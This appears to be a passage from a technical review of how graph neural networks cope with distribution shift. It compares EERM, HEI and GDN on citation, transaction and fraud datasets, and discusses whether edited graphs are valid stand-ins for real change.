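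| 2016–2018 | 39.9 ± 2.5 | 40.4 ± 1.3 | 45.1 ± 0.6 | 48.6 ± 0.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 36.7 ± 2.5 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 41.5 ± 0.6 | 44.9 ± 0.6 |

EERM seems to help the two networks in different ways. With GraphSAGE, it gives no benefit in the first period but cuts the later decline from 5.4 points to 2.6, as one would expect if it reduced reliance on patterns that fade. With GPR-GNN, it adds about 3 points in every period and reduces the decline only slightly, from 5.7 points to 5.0, which looks more like the effect of a generally better classifier.

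The fourth dataset, Elliptic, is a series of snapshots of Bitcoin transactions, and the classifier has to find the illicit ones. EERM raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 9.6% with GraphSAGE and 10.0% with GPR-GNN. Both EERM and ordinary training performed worse after a dark market closed, although the drop was larger for ordinary training. EERM's generated environments could not have included the closure, because its editors only rearrange links between existing transactions.

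These experiments don't isolate the effect of the edits, because EERM differs from ordinary training in both its edited graphs and its penalty on the variance of the loss. Comparing EERM with a version that uses the same penalty but random edits would show how much the trained editors contribute.

### A re-evaluation from 2025

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Structural Pitfalls*, compared EERM with ordinary training again, on the same six datasets and with four kinds of GNN. The table gives the change in average test score, in points, from using EERM. The shift comes from generated features in the first two datasets and from real differences between graphs or dates in the last three.

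| Network | Amazon-Photo | Cora | Elliptic | Twitch | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | +1.5 | −6.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| GraphSAGE | +8.0 | +0.1 | +10.3 | +0.9 | out of memory |
| GAT | −0.9 | −16.6 | +4.8 | −1.1 | +4.2 |
| GPR-GNN | +6.1 | +3.2 | +11.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 |

EERM does better in eight of the eleven comparisons on real shifts, but most gains outside Elliptic are small. On Elliptic, the results agree with the 2022 results for the two GNNs that Wu and colleagues used. On the arXiv network, EERM ran out of memory with all four GNNs on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so the re-evaluation can't confirm the gains in the year-by-year table.

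The Cora result contradicts the earlier finding that EERM helps a GCN there. But the two versions of the experiment may differ a good deal, since ordinary training scored 93.9% in this one and 68.2% in Wang, Tan and colleagues' comparison from the same year.

The table also gives a rough check of whether gains on a generated shift predict gains on a real one. Ranking the networks by EERM's effect gives the same order on Cora and Twitch: GAT, GCN, GraphSAGE, GPR-GNN. Two orderings of four networks would match by chance once in 24 times, and a chance match is more likely when several pairs of datasets can be compared. On Facebook, the three networks with results rank in the reverse of their Cora order.

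With ordinary training, the mismatch between generated and real shifts is clearer. GPR-GNN scored the lowest of the four networks on both datasets with generated features (84.8% and 84.0%), but the highest on Facebook (54.4%) and on the arXiv network (40.9%, against 36.9% to 37.9% for the others). Choosing a network by its score under generated shifts would therefore have ruled out the one that performed best on later arXiv papers. The mismatch may be partly because a GNN with random weights produced the labels in the generated datasets, which could suit some designs better than others.

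Zhang and colleagues also report how an ordinary GCN performs on later data. On arXiv, its accuracy was 47.9% on papers from before 2011, 44.5% on those from 2011 to 2014 and 38.9% on those from 2014 to 2020. (The paper puts the total loss at 9.96%, but its figures give 8.96 points.) On Elliptic, the F1 score fell from 90.1% to 78.8% and then to 51.0%. The first figure in each series comes from the training period, so some of the first drop is ordinary overfitting. The second drop, of 5.5 points on arXiv and 27.8 on Elliptic, is a better measure of the shift.

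One part of the paper does use edge edits at test time, to evaluate its own method, GOAT, which adjusts the node features of each test graph to suit a trained GNN and leaves the links alone. On Cora, some links were deleted at random and an equal number added. GOAT improved the GCN by an average of 2% with a quarter of the links edited, and GPR-GNN by 0.5% at every level of editing. On Elliptic, where the shift is real, it improved the GCN by 1.7 points and GPR-GNN by 17.5. GPR-GNN therefore gained less than the GCN on edited graphs but far more on the real shift. Because GOAT adapts to every test graph, this comparison concerns how well a repair carries over rather than reliance on links. It is still one of the few cases where the same models were tested on both edge edits and real change.

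### Graphs with low homophily

A more basic objection is that edits may not produce the relevant shift at all. In *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied heterophilic graphs, in which most links join nodes of different classes. Some nodes in these graphs still have neighbours mostly of their own class, and such nodes can be more common in the training set than in the test set. The researchers argue that altering links doesn't consistently change this mix, so methods like EERM train on environments with much the same neighbour patterns.

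Suppose a graph has five equally large classes, so a randomly added neighbour shares a node's class with probability 0.2. If one of a node's five neighbours is in its own class, adding one random neighbour leaves the expected share of same-class neighbours at 0.2. If four of the five are in its class, the expected share falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Random additions therefore change the neighbour patterns of homophilic nodes but hardly affect nodes whose same-class share is already near chance.

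Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, HEI, which sorts the training nodes into environments instead of making edited copies. It estimates each node's neighbour pattern from how similar the node is to its neighbours, then trains a small network to do the sorting. This network is trained to find groups in which the shared classifier does worse than one trained for that group alone, and the shared classifier is trained to close the gap.

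They split the test nodes of six datasets at the median homophily. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier called LINKX on the lower-homophily half.

| Dataset | ERM | EERM | HEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 16.8% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Squirrel | 28.2% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| Actor | 33.4% | 22.7% | 35.4% |
| Penn94 | 81.1% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| arxiv-year | 48.4% | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| twitch-gamer | 46.4% | 48.4% | 49.2% |

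HEI performs best throughout the table, which supports finding environments inside the graph. The evidence that edited environments don't help is weaker, because EERM beat ordinary training on four of the six datasets here and on five of six with a second classifier, GloGNN++, though many of the gains are within one standard deviation.

EERM's worst result is a loss of almost 11 points on Actor, but the edits may not be the cause. ReNode, which reweights training nodes, fell to 23.3% on the same nodes. Three later methods that also train on altered copies of the graph scored between 33.5% and 34.1%, slightly above ordinary training.

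In a separate, more direct test of the edits, Yang and colleagues applied the variance penalty to randomly chosen groups of training nodes, with no edits. In some cases this helped more than EERM did. They conclude that nodes in one graph belong to different environments. But random groups should all have about the same mix of neighbour patterns, so the penalty probably helped by acting as a general restraint on the classifier. Either way, the result suggests that EERM's edits sometimes contribute nothing.

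The best reply to the objection is that it applies to editors with the wrong objective. EERM rewards its editors for varying the loss, and the reward includes no measure of neighbour patterns. DICE always lowers homophily, but an editor could learn to raise or lower it for chosen nodes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalized Graph Anomaly Detection with Homophily-aware Environment Mixup* (2025) takes this approach, using adversarial training to adjust link weights and produce environments with varied homophily. It reports better results than earlier methods on real datasets with structural shifts. In its account, ordinary detectors trained on highly homophilic data learn "homophilic shortcuts" that fail when homophily falls. Because the edits are part of training, the result provides little evidence of how well an edited test set would substitute for a real one.

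### Fraud detection, with and without an attack

In fraud detection, researchers have studied a real gap in homophily and also created one with an attack. *Alleviating Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the real gap in a network of Amazon reviewers. On average, 11.3% of a fraudulent user's neighbours in the training set were also fraudulent, compared with 4.3% in the test set. For normal users, the share of fraudulent neighbours barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

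This shift makes a fraudulent neighbour much weaker evidence of fraud. Such a neighbour is 5.4 times as common around a fraudster as around a normal user in the training set, but only 1.8 times as common in the test set. A classifier that learned the first ratio would put far too much weight on fraudulent neighbours. The shift looks small by the usual measure, heterophily, which rises only from 0.887 to 0.957 for fraudsters.

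The paper attributes gaps like this to human annotators, who find fraudsters more easily when they are linked to each other. That can't be the direct cause on Amazon, where the labels come from the share of helpful votes that each user received.

To study a stronger shift, Gao and colleagues also built a biased split, in which a node's probability of having a known label equals the share of its neighbours with the same label. Their method, GDN, lost less accuracy than the other detectors when the biased split replaced the normal one. If this labelling rule applies to both classes, it leaves very few fraudsters with known labels, because most of a fraudster's neighbours are normal. The biased split would then change the class balance as well as the neighbour patterns.

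The closest published case to an edge-editing test is a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues, who used an attack to create the gap instead. They report that GDN improved accuracy and robustness under this shift too.

How closely an attack could imitate the gap on Amazon depends on which edits it makes. Take a fraudster with 100 neighbours, 11.3 of them fraudulent on average. Three kinds of edit would reduce the fraudulent share to 4.3%:

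| Edit | Edits needed | Neighbours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add links to normal users | 163 | 263 |
| Delete links to fraudsters | 7.3 | 92.7 |
| Replace fraudulent neighbours with normal ones | 7 | 100 |

All three produce the same heterophily, but the first also multiplies the number of neighbours by 2.6. Gradient attacks mostly add links, so an attack that matched the natural gap in heterophily could still produce neighbourhoods unlike those in the test data. A closer imitation of the real shift would also match the number of neighbours and leave normal users' neighbourhoods almost unchanged, as they are in the real data.

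Yang and colleagues provide some independent evidence on whether success against the attack carries over, because they included GDN in their tests on unedited graphs. With LINKX, GDN beat ordinary training on low-homophily nodes in five of the six datasets, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. So a method that coped with a gap created by the attack also helped modestly with natural differences in homophily between groups of nodes. But this is only one method, and its designers had both kinds of shift in mind.

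### Training and testing with one editor

If the same editor produces both the training graphs and the test graphs, a good score may only show that the classifier has learned the patterns in that editor's changes. For example, if an editor always links papers with dissimilar words, a classifier trained on its output can learn to discount such links and pass the test while still relying on a pattern that the editor never changes. Using new random draws or a new graph doesn't solve this, because the editor still makes the same kind of change.

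A tester would reveal the problem by training one classifier with each editor, then testing every classifier on every editor's output and on at least one real shift.

| Edits used in training | Test: random edits | Test: DICE | Test: gradient editor | Test: later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| DICE | 75% | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| Gradient editor | 75% | 67% | 72% | 56% |

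Training with DICE adds 7 points on DICE's own edits, and training with the gradient editor adds 12 points on that editor's edits. Neither adds more than 1 point anywhere else. A researcher who tested each classifier only on the editor used to train it would conclude that both methods work, but neither helps with later papers. Gains in the other columns as well would have been much better evidence that the classifiers had stopped relying on unstable links.

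No published benchmark appears to have filled in such a table with real results. With a larger set of classifiers, a tester could also check directly whether accuracy on edited graphs predicts accuracy on later papers, by comparing how the classifiers rank on each. For ten classifiers, the rank correlation would need to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Even a high correlation between accuracy on the edited graphs and accuracy on later papers might mean little, since a better classifier tends to score higher on every test. The edited graphs are informative only if accuracy on them predicts accuracy on later papers better than accuracy on the unedited graph does. One way to check is to compare classifiers with similar accuracy on the unedited graph and see whether those that lose less accuracy on the edited graphs also lose less on later papers.

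GNNEvaluator (2023) learns from simulated shifts to estimate how accurate a trained GNN will be on an unseen graph, without using that graph's labels. An estimator trained only on simulated shifts may be accurate on other simulated shifts but inaccurate on real ones, such as a change of date or place. Testing it on a kind of simulated shift left out of its training would give an early warning of this problem, but only labelled data from real shifts can show how far to trust its estimates.
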